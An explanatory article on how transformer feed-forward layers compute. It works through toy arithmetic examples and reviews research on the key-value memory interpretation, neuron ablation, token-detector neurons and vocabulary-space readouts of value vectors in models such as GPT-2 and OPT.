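# How Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Compute: Memory, Lookup and Routing Models

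## What a feed-forward layer computes

A transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models, has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in a text, and the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. In a standard transformer layer, the feed-forward layer holds about two thirds of the parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, count 8d² parameters in the feed-forward layer and 4d² in attention, where d is the length of the vectors that pass through the model.

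Researchers agree on the short piece of algebra that defines a feed-forward layer but disagree about how to interpret it. Some describe the layer as a table of separate entries, some as a single memory spread across all the weights, and some as a collection of neurons that each store facts. A 2026 proposal describes part of the layer as a set of switches.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predict each next token from the ones before it. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for every position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, plus information about its position. Each attention layer and feed-forward layer then computes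 an update from the current vector and adds the update to it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and every weight matrix to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

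GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of the model, has 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page. Researchers usually number the layers from 0, so the last is layer 11. Each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream, and its two weight matrices hold about 4.7 million numbers. The twelve feed-forward layers together hold 57 million of the model's 124 million parameters. This share is below two thirds because the token embeddings hold another 39 million.

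The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so it has no direct access to the rest of the text. A neuron can respond to the phrase "in large part" at the word "part" only because attention has already copied information about the earlier words into the residual stream at that position.

### The neuron equation

A neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward layer. It has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both vectors as long as the stream, and a single number bᵢ called a bias. For a stream vector x, the neuron's activation is

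hᵢ = f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the output of a layer with n neurons is

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ + c

where c is one more bias vector, the same for every token. The dot in kᵢ · x stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a large positive number when they point in similar directions. So the key determines how strongly the neuron activates, the value determines the direction in which it pushes the stream, and the activation sets the size of the push. The words "key" and "value" come from the reading of the layer as a memory, but here they are only labels for two vectors.

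Most papers stack the keys into one matrix and the values into another and write the layer as two matrix multiplications with f in between, which is the same calculation. The notation usually omits layer normalisation, in which GPT-2 rescales the stream before passing it to each layer. The x in the equation is therefore the rescaled vector, but the layer adds its output to the original one.

The function f does essential work. Without it the two matrices would multiply out into one, and the layer could do nothing beyond a single linear transformation. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. GPT-2 uses a smoother relative, GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define as

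GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. They arrived at it by imagining a random switch that passes z through unchanged with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero; GELU is the average result. At z = 3 it gives 2.996, and at z = −3 it gives −0.004. For strongly positive inputs, then, it is close to the identity, and for strongly negative ones it is close to zero. In between it dips slightly negative, to a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75.

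GELU's small dip below zero makes it harder to count active neurons. A ReLU neuron's output is either zero or positive, and Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer of their ReLU model were above zero on a typical input. A GELU neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so calling the neuron "active" or "firing" requires a threshold. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) counts a neuron as firing when its GELU output exceeds 0.1. The follow-up, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), uses the absolute value of the output instead. At z = −1 the output is −0.16, so the neuron counts as firing only under the second rule.

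### A layer with three neurons

This example uses a stream of only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and a layer with three neurons. It sets the output bias c to zero and omits the rescaling.

| Neuron | Key | Bias | Key · x + bias | ReLU | GELU | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.95 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | (−1, 1) |

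With ReLU, neuron 1 contributes 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 2), neuron 2 contributes nothing, and neuron 3 contributes (−1, 1). The layer outputs their sum, (−1, 3), which changes the stream from (2, 1) to (1, 4).

With GELU the output is (−1.32, 2.80). Part of the difference comes from neurons 1 and 3, which activate a little less. The rest comes from neuron 2, whose small negative activation multiplies a long value vector and lowers the first coordinate by about 0.48. In a layer with thousands of neurons, many neurons with small negative activations contribute to the sum.

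### Gated neurons

Most recent models use a different kind of neuron, with two input vectors. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions of the idea, of which SwiGLU became the most widely used. Leaving out biases, the activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

hᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (kᵢ · x)

where gᵢ is the additional vector, called the gate, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve much like GELU. The output is still the sum of the values weighted by the activations. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, write it out in this form and treat the gates as a second set of keys.

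A third weight matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. On a task of filling in missing stretches of text, the average log loss fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer did not explain why this works and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that SwiGLU is standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

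The extra vector lets a neuron add or subtract a large multiple of its value vector, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A GELU neuron's activation never goes below −0.17, so in practice it only adds. Suppose neuron 1 above had the gate (1, 0) and the key (0, −1). With x = (2, 1), the gate product is 2, which Swish turns into 1.76, and the key product is −1. The activation is −1.76, so the neuron subtracts 1.76 times its value from the stream. With x = (2, −1), the gate product is still 2 but the key product is +1, so the activation is +1.76 and the neuron adds the same amount.

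Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both the key and the value leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of the value vector is therefore arbitrary until one knows the sign of the neuron's activation.

### Reading a value vector as words

To make a prediction after the last layer, the model multiplies the stream's final vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. In GPT-2, the unembedding is the same table as the input embeddings, used in reverse.

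The toy model can be given a vocabulary of two words, with (1, 0) for "tea" and (0, 1) for "coffee". Before the ReLU layer, the stream is (2, 1), so "tea" scores 2 and "coffee" scores 1, and softmax gives "coffee" a probability of 27%. After the layer, the stream is (1, 4), and the probability of "coffee" rises to 95%.

One can also apply the unembedding to a single value vector. Neuron 3's value, (−1, 1), gives −1 for "tea" and 1 for "coffee", so the neuron favours "coffee" over "tea" whenever it activates. In a real model, this ranks the whole vocabulary, and researchers look at the top of the ranking. Geva and colleagues did this for one value vector in the fifteenth layer of a 16-layer model and found "part" ranked first. They explain that they use the ranking rather than the probabilities because the activation multiplies the value, which scales all the scores by the same factor without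 changing their order. This holds for positive activations. A negative activation reverses the order, and for gated neurons the bottom of the ranking can matter as much as the top.

The readout assumes that a vector in the middle of the network means the same thing as it would at the end. Geva and colleagues call that assumption naive. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, had applied the unembedding to GPT-2's entire stream after each layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and found sensible intermediate guesses. Partway through the network, the model's best continuation of "an aut" was "oreceptor", and only later the correct "oregressive". nostalgebraist warns that the lens gives a partial view. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, could not get plausible predictions from BLOOM or GPT Neo with it. They attribute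 part of the problem to drift in how successive layers represent the same feature.

The readout is most reliable in the last feed-forward layer, because no later layer processes what a neuron writes there. Apart from a final rescaling of the stream, the neuron's whole effect on the prediction is to add the scores in its list, multiplied by its activation.

### Ablation and perplexity

A list of the words a neuron favours shows the direction in which it shifts the model's predictions. To learn whether that shift matters, researchers use ablation, in which they remove a component's output, run the model again and measure the change. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this, setting the output to zero or to an average value.

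The measured effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Setting neuron 3 of the toy layer to zero lowers the probability of "coffee" from 95% to 73%. If the neuron's average activation over many texts were 0.5, replacing its activation with that average would lower the probability only to 88%. Ablation effects also do not add up. Zeroing neuron 1 alone lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, the same as zeroing neuron 3 alone, but zeroing both lowers it by 68. Each neuron can partly compensate for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their combined importance.

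Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a whole text. It is the exponential of the average log loss, where the log loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A model that always split its probability equally among 32 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 32, and a perfect predictor would have 1. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh measures a perplexity of 31.79 for the intact GPT-2 Small on passages from Wikipedia. Zeroing a group of ten neurons in the last layer raised it to 32.20, or by 1.3%. Zeroing a different group of five raised it only to 31.86, although their combined output was more than twice as large on the tokens Balogh used to define the groups. Removing a large contribution to the stream can evidently have little effect on perplexity.

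Percentages need care when papers use different measures, such as loss and perplexity, which is the exponential of loss. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a recent Qwen model raised its loss by 2.9%. At GPT-2 Small's baseline, a 2.9% rise in loss would raise perplexity by about 11%.

### Where interpretation begins

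Everything so far is either arithmetic or measurement, and the arithmetic is exact. Balogh divided the 3,072 neurons of GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward layer into four groups, computed each group's output separately and added the results. The total matched the original layer's output to within 0.00006 in every coordinate. This confirms that the sum was computed correctly, but it is not evidence for the roles Balogh assigns to the groups, because any division of the neurons, even a random one, would have matched as well.

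An interpretive model includes further claims that could turn out to be false. Geva and colleagues observe that the equation has nearly the same form as an older kind of artificial memory. They separately conjecture that each key captures a pattern in the text and each value captures the tokens likely to follow it, and they test this experimentally. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh acknowledges that GELU's two regimes, near zero and near identity, are common knowledge, but makes the new claim that training has led particular neurons to use those regimes as a switch.

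Three questions make such models comparable, one for each part of the equation.

- **What makes a neuron fire?** The key fixes a direction in the stream, but it remains open whether the inputs that line up with it have anything in common that a person could state. They may not, particularly if the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.
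- **What does the neuron write?** Its value might promote a few related words, suppress some, or have an effect that only later layers bring out.
- **How do the contributions combine?** If a few large terms dominate the sum, one can study neurons singly. If hundreds of terms reinforce and cancel one another, the output may resemble none of them, and a correct description of every neuron could still fail to predict what the layer does.

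## Each neuron as a memory slot

The key-value memory model treats a feed-forward layer as a table with one slot per neuron. Each slot has a key, which describes a kind of text, and a value, which holds the words that tend to follow such text. The neuron's activation measures how well the current text matches the key. Geva and colleagues gave the model its best-known form, and it is still widely used. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, lists it under one of two main hypotheses about how language models store knowledge, and *MemoryLLM* (2026) builds a new architecture on it.

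### Memory networks

The terms "key" and "value" come from earlier networks with an explicit memory. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) trained a network of this kind to answer questions about very short stories. In one story, Sam picks up an apple in the kitchen, walks to the bedroom and drops it, and the question is "Where is the apple?"

The network computes two vectors for each sentence of the story, one for matching and one for output, and a vector u for the question. It takes the dot product of u with every matching vector and passes the scores through a softmax to get a weight for each sentence. It then adds the weighted sum of the output vectors to u. The network can either use the new u to produce the answer or go through the memory again with it. Questions that depend on several sentences need more than one pass.

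In the last step, a memory network adds the memory's output to a running vector, just as a feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream. But a memory network fills its slots with the sentences of the current story, while a feed-forward layer uses the same keys and values for every text, because they are weights fixed during training.

In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) noted that a feed-forward layer becomes a form of attention over a fixed set of keys and values if you drop the biases and replace ReLU with a softmax. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, credit this observation to the original 2017 transformer paper. Sukhbaatar and colleagues applied it by removing the feed-forward layers and adding learned key-value pairs, which they called persistent vectors, to each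 attention layer. The layer attends to these vectors along with the text.

On a benchmark of predicting Wikipedia one character at a time, Sukhbaatar and colleagues' network of 114 million parameters scored 0.98 bits per character, the same as a transformer of 209 million. A version without persistent vectors performed poorly. A true slot memory can therefore replace the feed-forward layer. As Geva and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary feed-forward layers work this way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested a network that kept the feed-forward layer separate and only replaced ReLU with softmax, and it did less well than their full design.

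### What the missing softmax changes

With the biases left out, the two equations differ only in how they weight the values:

memory network: output = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ, where pᵢ = exp(kᵢ · x) / (exp(k₁ · x) + … + exp(kₙ · x))

feed-forward layer: output = h₁v₁ + … + hₙvₙ, where hᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

The weight pᵢ depends on every key in the layer because all the scores appear in its denominator, while the activation hᵢ depends only on neuron i's own key. The three-neuron layer from the previous section, with scores of 2, −1 and 1 (biases included), shows the difference. The last two columns add a fourth neuron with a score of 2.

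| Neuron | Score | Softmax weight | ReLU activation | Softmax, with neuron 4 | ReLU, with neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | | | 0.41 | 2 |

Adding the new neuron reduces the weights of the other three under softmax but leaves them unchanged under ReLU. Any number of feed-forward neurons can therefore be strongly active at once. The layer adds their values, whereas a memory network would average them, so the layer's output can grow with each additional active neuron and isn't limited to the length of the longest value.

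The feed-forward layer can also write nothing, because every ReLU activation is zero when every score is negative. Softmax weights, however, add up to 1 whatever the scores are. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studied a task in which attention must write an average of the earlier tokens at one trigger token and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proved that a single softmax attention layer can approach a perfect score only by putting nearly all its weight on the start-of-text token whenever the trigger is absent. ReLU attention solves the same task with no weight on that token. For the same reason, a feed-forward layer with a softmax would presumably need some empty slots for tokens where it should write nothing.

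ReLU also matches less selectively than the exponential inside a softmax. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assumed random keys and values and calculated how much the other slots interfere when the input is an exact copy of one stored key. With ReLU, the interference has about N/(2d) times the power of the right answer, for N slots and vectors of length d. With GPT-2 Small's dimensions that ratio is 2, so the wrong slots together would outweigh the right one. With the exponential, the interference at this size would be negligible.

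The calculation assumes random keys, unlike those in a trained model, and leaves out biases, which can keep a neuron at zero when a match is weak. The ratio of 2 is therefore not an estimate for GPT-2, but it does mean that the equation's form doesn't guarantee a clean lookup, so training would have to produce one. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, and that imprecise matching is useful because it lets several unrelated facts share a slot.

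### What the slot model predicts

Geva and colleagues' conjecture makes two predictions that can fail separately: keys match recognisable patterns, and values match what follows them.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) constructs by hand a layer that meets both conditions perfectly. The layer has one neuron for each word in the vocabulary. Each neuron's key is its word's embedding, and its value encodes the log probability of every possible next word. As long as the embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another, the current word activates its own neuron and hardly any other, and that neuron outputs the right distribution.

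But it covers only pairs of adjacent words, and even that requires one neuron per word. GPT-2 Small has about sixteen times as many tokens in its vocabulary as neurons in a layer, and it has to predict from much longer stretches of text. We have to study trained models, including GPT-2 Small, to find out whether their neurons resemble dictionary entries.

### Testing the keys

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model that other researchers had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they computed how strongly its key matched at every position in every sentence of the training text, and kept the 25 sentence beginnings (prefixes) with the strongest match.

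Graduate students in language processing then read the lists and described any pattern that appeared in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They also labelled each pattern shallow (such as a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (such as a shared topic). They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern.

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more typical of layers 10 to 16. For one neuron in layer 1, all the listed examples ended with "substitutes". For one in layer 6, they ended with "base" or "bases" and were about the military. The examples for a neuron in layer 13 broke off partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and those for one in layer 16 were about television shows but shared no wording.

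In a follow-up experiment that did not rely on human judgment, Geva and colleagues took the 50 best-matching prefixes for each of 1,600 neurons, deleted one token from each prefix and measured how much the neuron's activation changed. Deleting the last token had a larger effect than deleting the first. The last token mattered less in the upper layers, as one would expect if neurons there respond more to the subject of a passage than to its final word.

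### Testing the values

The evidence for the second half of the conjecture is weaker. Geva and colleagues used the unembedding to rank the vocabulary for each value, then compared the top-ranked word with the word that followed the neuron's best-matching prefix. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose, but only to 3.5%, or roughly 140 of a layer's 4,096 neurons.

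"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" compares the 3.5% agreement rate with the 0.0004% expected from picking a word at random from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000, a nearly 9,000-fold difference. That baseline is too low because it treats all words as equally common, while "the" alone makes up about one word in twenty in real text. A value with "the" at the top would therefore match the next word of an unrelated prefix about 5% of the time. A fairer baseline would pair each key with another neuron's value, which would keep the common words and break only the link between key and value.

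In other ways the test is strict, because a sentence about a television show can continue with almost any word. Even a value that held the correct distribution for such sentences would usually miss the actual next word. Geva and colleagues therefore also checked where that word ranked in the value's distribution, and found that it ranked higher in later layers. They then examined the 100 values that put the highest probability on a single word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the neuron's 50 best-matching prefixes continued with that word.

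The best cases look like dictionary entries. One neuron's value ranks "part" highest, and "part" was the next word in 92% of that neuron's 50 prefixes, including one that ended "owing in large". For a neuron whose value ranks "line" highest, the figure was 84%. Others among the 46 values with a match had far fewer matches. For example, "jail" followed only two of its neuron's 50 prefixes (4%). The remaining 54 values had no match, although Geva and colleagues had selected them for giving their top words the highest probabilities.

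The near-zero agreement in the lower layers is harder to interpret because the unembedding is less reliable there. But Geva and colleagues recognise that attributing the result to the unembedding raises a problem. If the model only looked up distributions and added them together, every layer should write in the same format. A change of format would mean that the model does something besides lookup, perhaps through interaction with attention.

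### Hundreds of slots at once

A dictionary lookup uses one entry, but in the model Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activates 10% to 50% of the neurons in each layer, or about 400 to 2,000 entries. For 4,000 prefixes from held-out text, they compared the top-ranked word of each layer's whole output with the top-ranked word of each neuron's value. In every layer, the output's top word matched no neuron's top word in at least about 68% of cases.

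Simple addition can produce this result. Suppose one value gives "tea" a score of 3, "coffee" 2 and "milk" 0, and another gives "tea" 0, "coffee" 2 and "milk" 3. Their sum puts "coffee" first with 4, ahead of "tea" and "milk" with 3 each, although neither value ranks it first. The 68% is therefore consistent with the claim that each value holds plausible continuations. But it is a reason not to call the layer's operation a lookup, since the answer depends on the sum of many partial and conflicting entries.

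When the layer's top word did match that of some neuron, 60% of the examples involved very common words such as "the" or "of", and 43% had a prefix shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may have "cached" very common patterns in individual neurons. But the share of predictions that come from one dominant slot could be well below the 32% that had a match, because their definition counts a neuron as a match whether or not it is active on the prefix, and among 4,096 neurons a few are likely to have "the" as their top word anyway.

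Something similar happens when the layer adds its output to the residual stream. The word that the stream already ranked first usually stays first, even though the feed-forward layer would have chosen another. When the top word does change, it seldom becomes the layer's choice. More often, it becomes a word that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. Geva and colleagues wonder whether the layer sometimes works as a veto, lowering the top word's score so that another word replaces it.

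They examined 100 such changes in the last layer. The new word was related to the old one in 34 cases, as when "later" became "earlier", and semantically distant in the other 66, as when "people" became "same".

### What top-activating examples can and cannot show

The finding that every key has a recognisable pattern is based on 25 examples per neuron. A typical token activates at least a tenth of the neurons, so the average neuron is active on at least 10 million of the 100 million tokens in WikiText-103. The students saw only the strongest of these activations, and the patterns they found may not hold for the millions of weaker ones, which also add to the layer's output.

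One list that Geva and colleagues print in full, for a neuron in layer 5, illustrates the problem. Most of its 25 prefixes end with the word "press". Some are about pressing a button and others about journalists. The annotator recorded two patterns, "Ends with the word 'press'" and "Press/news related". Three prefixes fit neither pattern, and two of them end with "switched". The neuron may respond to something that "press" and "switched" have in common, such as operating a device, or to several unrelated things. The list is not enough to tell which, and it does not show how often "press" appears in the corpus without activating the neuron.

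Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that such lists can mislead. BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They took one of these numbers, which they call neuron 221, and found the sentences that made it largest. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. Each list by itself suggested a simple meaning. Across four collections of text, the neurons they examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

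They also ran a control that Geva and colleagues did not. Two annotators judged lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list contained the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction in the vector space, or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
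| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions did as well as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Geva and colleagues had set their threshold at three prefixes because randomly drawn sentences would rarely share a pattern that often. The table suggests that this test is too easy, because the top examples for a random direction can also share a pattern.

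The result does not transfer directly to feed-forward layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues' "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output vector, which have no special status, so one would expect random directions to match them. In a feed-forward layer, the function f acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful patterns with individual units. Feed-forward keys might therefore beat random directions in the same experiment. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the separate question of whether other directions are easier to interpret, by comparing neurons with directions that a second network has learned.

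A narrower claim may be safer. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) looks only at neurons that promote one specific next token, and argues that these are more likely than others to behave consistently. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two different kinds of text. But the paper also leaves out what the neurons do below their maximum range.

### Tests that use all the activations

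An explanation of a neuron claims that the neuron activates on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both claims in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI, over 1,000 of the explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning that they accounted for most of what the neuron did at its most active. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the low yield partly to neurons that respond to several concepts at once. Huang and colleagues studied these explanations and found that even the ones GPT-4 was most confident in had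 high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether they carried the concepts in their explanations, and found little or no causal effect.

Some neurons pass a strict test for detecting particular tokens. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded every neuron activation over more than 5 million tokens. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either active or inactive on a given token. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the times one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations.

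The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. One is active on "weather" with or without a capital letter, another on "he", "him" and "himself", and another on "school" and its variants. Their values fit the second half of the slot model reasonably well. The "weather" neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", both natural continuations. It also suppresses "weather" itself, and more than 80% of the token detectors suppress their own triggers in this way. Geva and colleagues could not have seen this effect because they looked at top-ranked words.

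These token detectors are close to Wang and Sato's dictionary entries, but they make up only around 0.2% of the roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons in the largest OPT model. That figure excludes the neurons Voita and colleagues found that respond to longer phrases, and any that respond to a topic, which their method could not identify. The token and phrase detectors are both in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues suggest that the simple patterns handled there are few enough for some to have their own neuron, while the finer distinctions in the upper layers far outnumber the available neurons.

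Many other neurons in the first half were never active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% stayed at zero over 20 million tokens of varied text. They may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in that text. They are also another reason to be careful with top examples, since ranking texts by how well they match a key produces a list of 25 even for a neuron that none of them activates.

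The neurons that fit the slot model worst respond to position. Some are active only within certain ranges of positions, counted from the start of the text, regardless of the words there. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons have ranges of the same shape, each shifted slightly from the last, and together they cover every position. Their keys match no pattern in the wording, and their values do not seem to favour any meaningful set of next words. Neurons of this kind were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters but were absent from larger ones, where the neurons that still track position do so less precisely. Voita and colleagues conclude that the slot model describes some neurons but not others.

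## What a neuron's output does to the prediction

The slot model's claims about keys and values are separate, so one can test the claim about values even for neurons whose keys match no recognisable pattern. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, whatever activated it. One can calculate the effect of that addition on every word in the vocabulary with a few lines of algebra.

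### From a value to a probability

Let e_w be the unembedding's vector for the word w. If the stream x went straight to the unembedding, the word's score would be e_w · x, and softmax would give it a probability proportional to exp(e_w · x). A neuron that adds hᵢvᵢ to the stream changes the score to

e_w · (x + hᵢvᵢ) = e_w · x + hᵢ(vᵢ · e_w)

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the unnormalised probability becomes

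exp(e_w · x) × exp(hᵢ vᵢ · e_w)

The neuron therefore multiplies each word's unnormalised probability by a factor specific to that word, exp(hᵢ vᵢ · e_w). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) separate the exponent into a static score vᵢ · e_w, which depends only on the word, and the activation hᵢ, which depends only on the text. When many neurons are active, their factors multiply.

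Suppose the toy model from earlier has a third word, "milk". A neuron with value (0.5, 1) and an activation of 2 adds (1, 2) to the stream x = (2, 1).

| Word | e_w | Score before | Neuron adds | Factor | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 2 | +1 | 2.72 | 3 | 58% | 49% |
| coffee | (0, 1) | 1 | +2 | 7.39 | 3 | 21% | 49% |
| milk | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 0 | 21% | 2% |

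Geva and colleagues write that a positive contribution to a word's score increases the word's probability and a negative one decreases it. This is true before softmax divides by the new total, but not always afterwards. For example, a neuron can add 1 to the score for "tea" and still make "tea" less likely by adding more to the score for "coffee".

Only differences between words' scores affect the prediction. Adding the same vector to every e_w would shift all of a neuron's static scores by the same amount without changing any probability. The sign of a score is therefore partly arbitrary, which matters for any claim that neurons mainly promote words or mainly suppress them.

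### Where the calculation stops being exact

The derivation assumes that the neuron's output reaches the unembedding unchanged. But for neurons in every layer except the last, later attention and feed-forward layers take the changed residual stream as input, so their own outputs can change too. These layers may also use the neuron's output for something other than word scores.

Even in the last layer, GPT-2 normalises the stream before the unembedding. Leaving out some learned constants, it divides each score by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates. The neuron's output changes σ to a new value σ′, so the word's score changes by

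hᵢ(vᵢ · e_w)/σ′ + (e_w · x)(1/σ′ − 1/σ)

The first term is the static score multiplied by a number that is the same for all words, so it keeps the words in the same order. The second term rescales the score each word already had. A neuron that acts mainly through the second term can make the model more or less confident without favouring any word. The usual shortcut treats σ as fixed and drops the second term.

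Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). On 1,000 passages, they compared the shortcut's estimate of each head's effect on the correct token's score with the actual change in that score when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average true effect. After they fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of σ, the error fell to zero.

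Baroni and colleagues did not measure individual neurons, so the 49% does not directly apply to a single neuron. A neuron writes less than a whole attention head, but its relative error need not be smaller, because both terms of the equation generally shrink in proportion when outputs are small.

The ranking of words seems more reliable than the size of the effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines three important neurons in the second-to-last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, on a task about years. The scores read directly from these neurons' values matched their measured direct effects except in magnitude. Geva and colleagues compared the 30 top-ranked tokens for every GPT-2 value before and after normalisation. The overlap was 64.5% of the combined list, or about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30, compared with close to zero for random vectors.

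### Values that promote concepts

Geva and colleagues examined whether a value's top words had anything in common, whereas the 2020 study of key-value memories had tested whether the top word was the next word in the text. They drew ten values at random from each layer of two models, the same 16-layer Wikipedia model as before and GPT-2 Small, 280 in total. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 top-ranked tokens for each value and recorded any pattern that covered at least four of them. This took an average of 8.5 minutes per value.

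Some of the lists are easy to read: one GPT-2 value's list includes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another's includes "which", "whose" and "whom". The students found about one concept per value in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the Wikipedia model, and they found concepts in all layers, not only the upper ones. They also judged the outputs of whole layers, and random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values.

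| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The random vectors provide the kind of control that the 2020 study of keys lacked. The students matched clearly more of the top tokens to concepts for real values than for random vectors. The gap is wider for semantic concepts, which covered 24.9% of the top tokens for GPT-2's values and 4% for random vectors. Still, the students found no concept for almost two thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues think their figures are underestimates because the lists contain word fragments and the task sometimes needs specialist knowledge.

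They take the low figures for whole-layer outputs as a reason to study values one at a time. But the table's figures for values and layer outputs leave out patterns of function words and punctuation. With those included, layer outputs reach 39.4% in the Wikipedia model and 46% in GPT-2, more than the 37% for GPT-2's single values. Words such as "the" and "of" are often the right prediction, so a layer that promotes them isn't necessarily hard to interpret.

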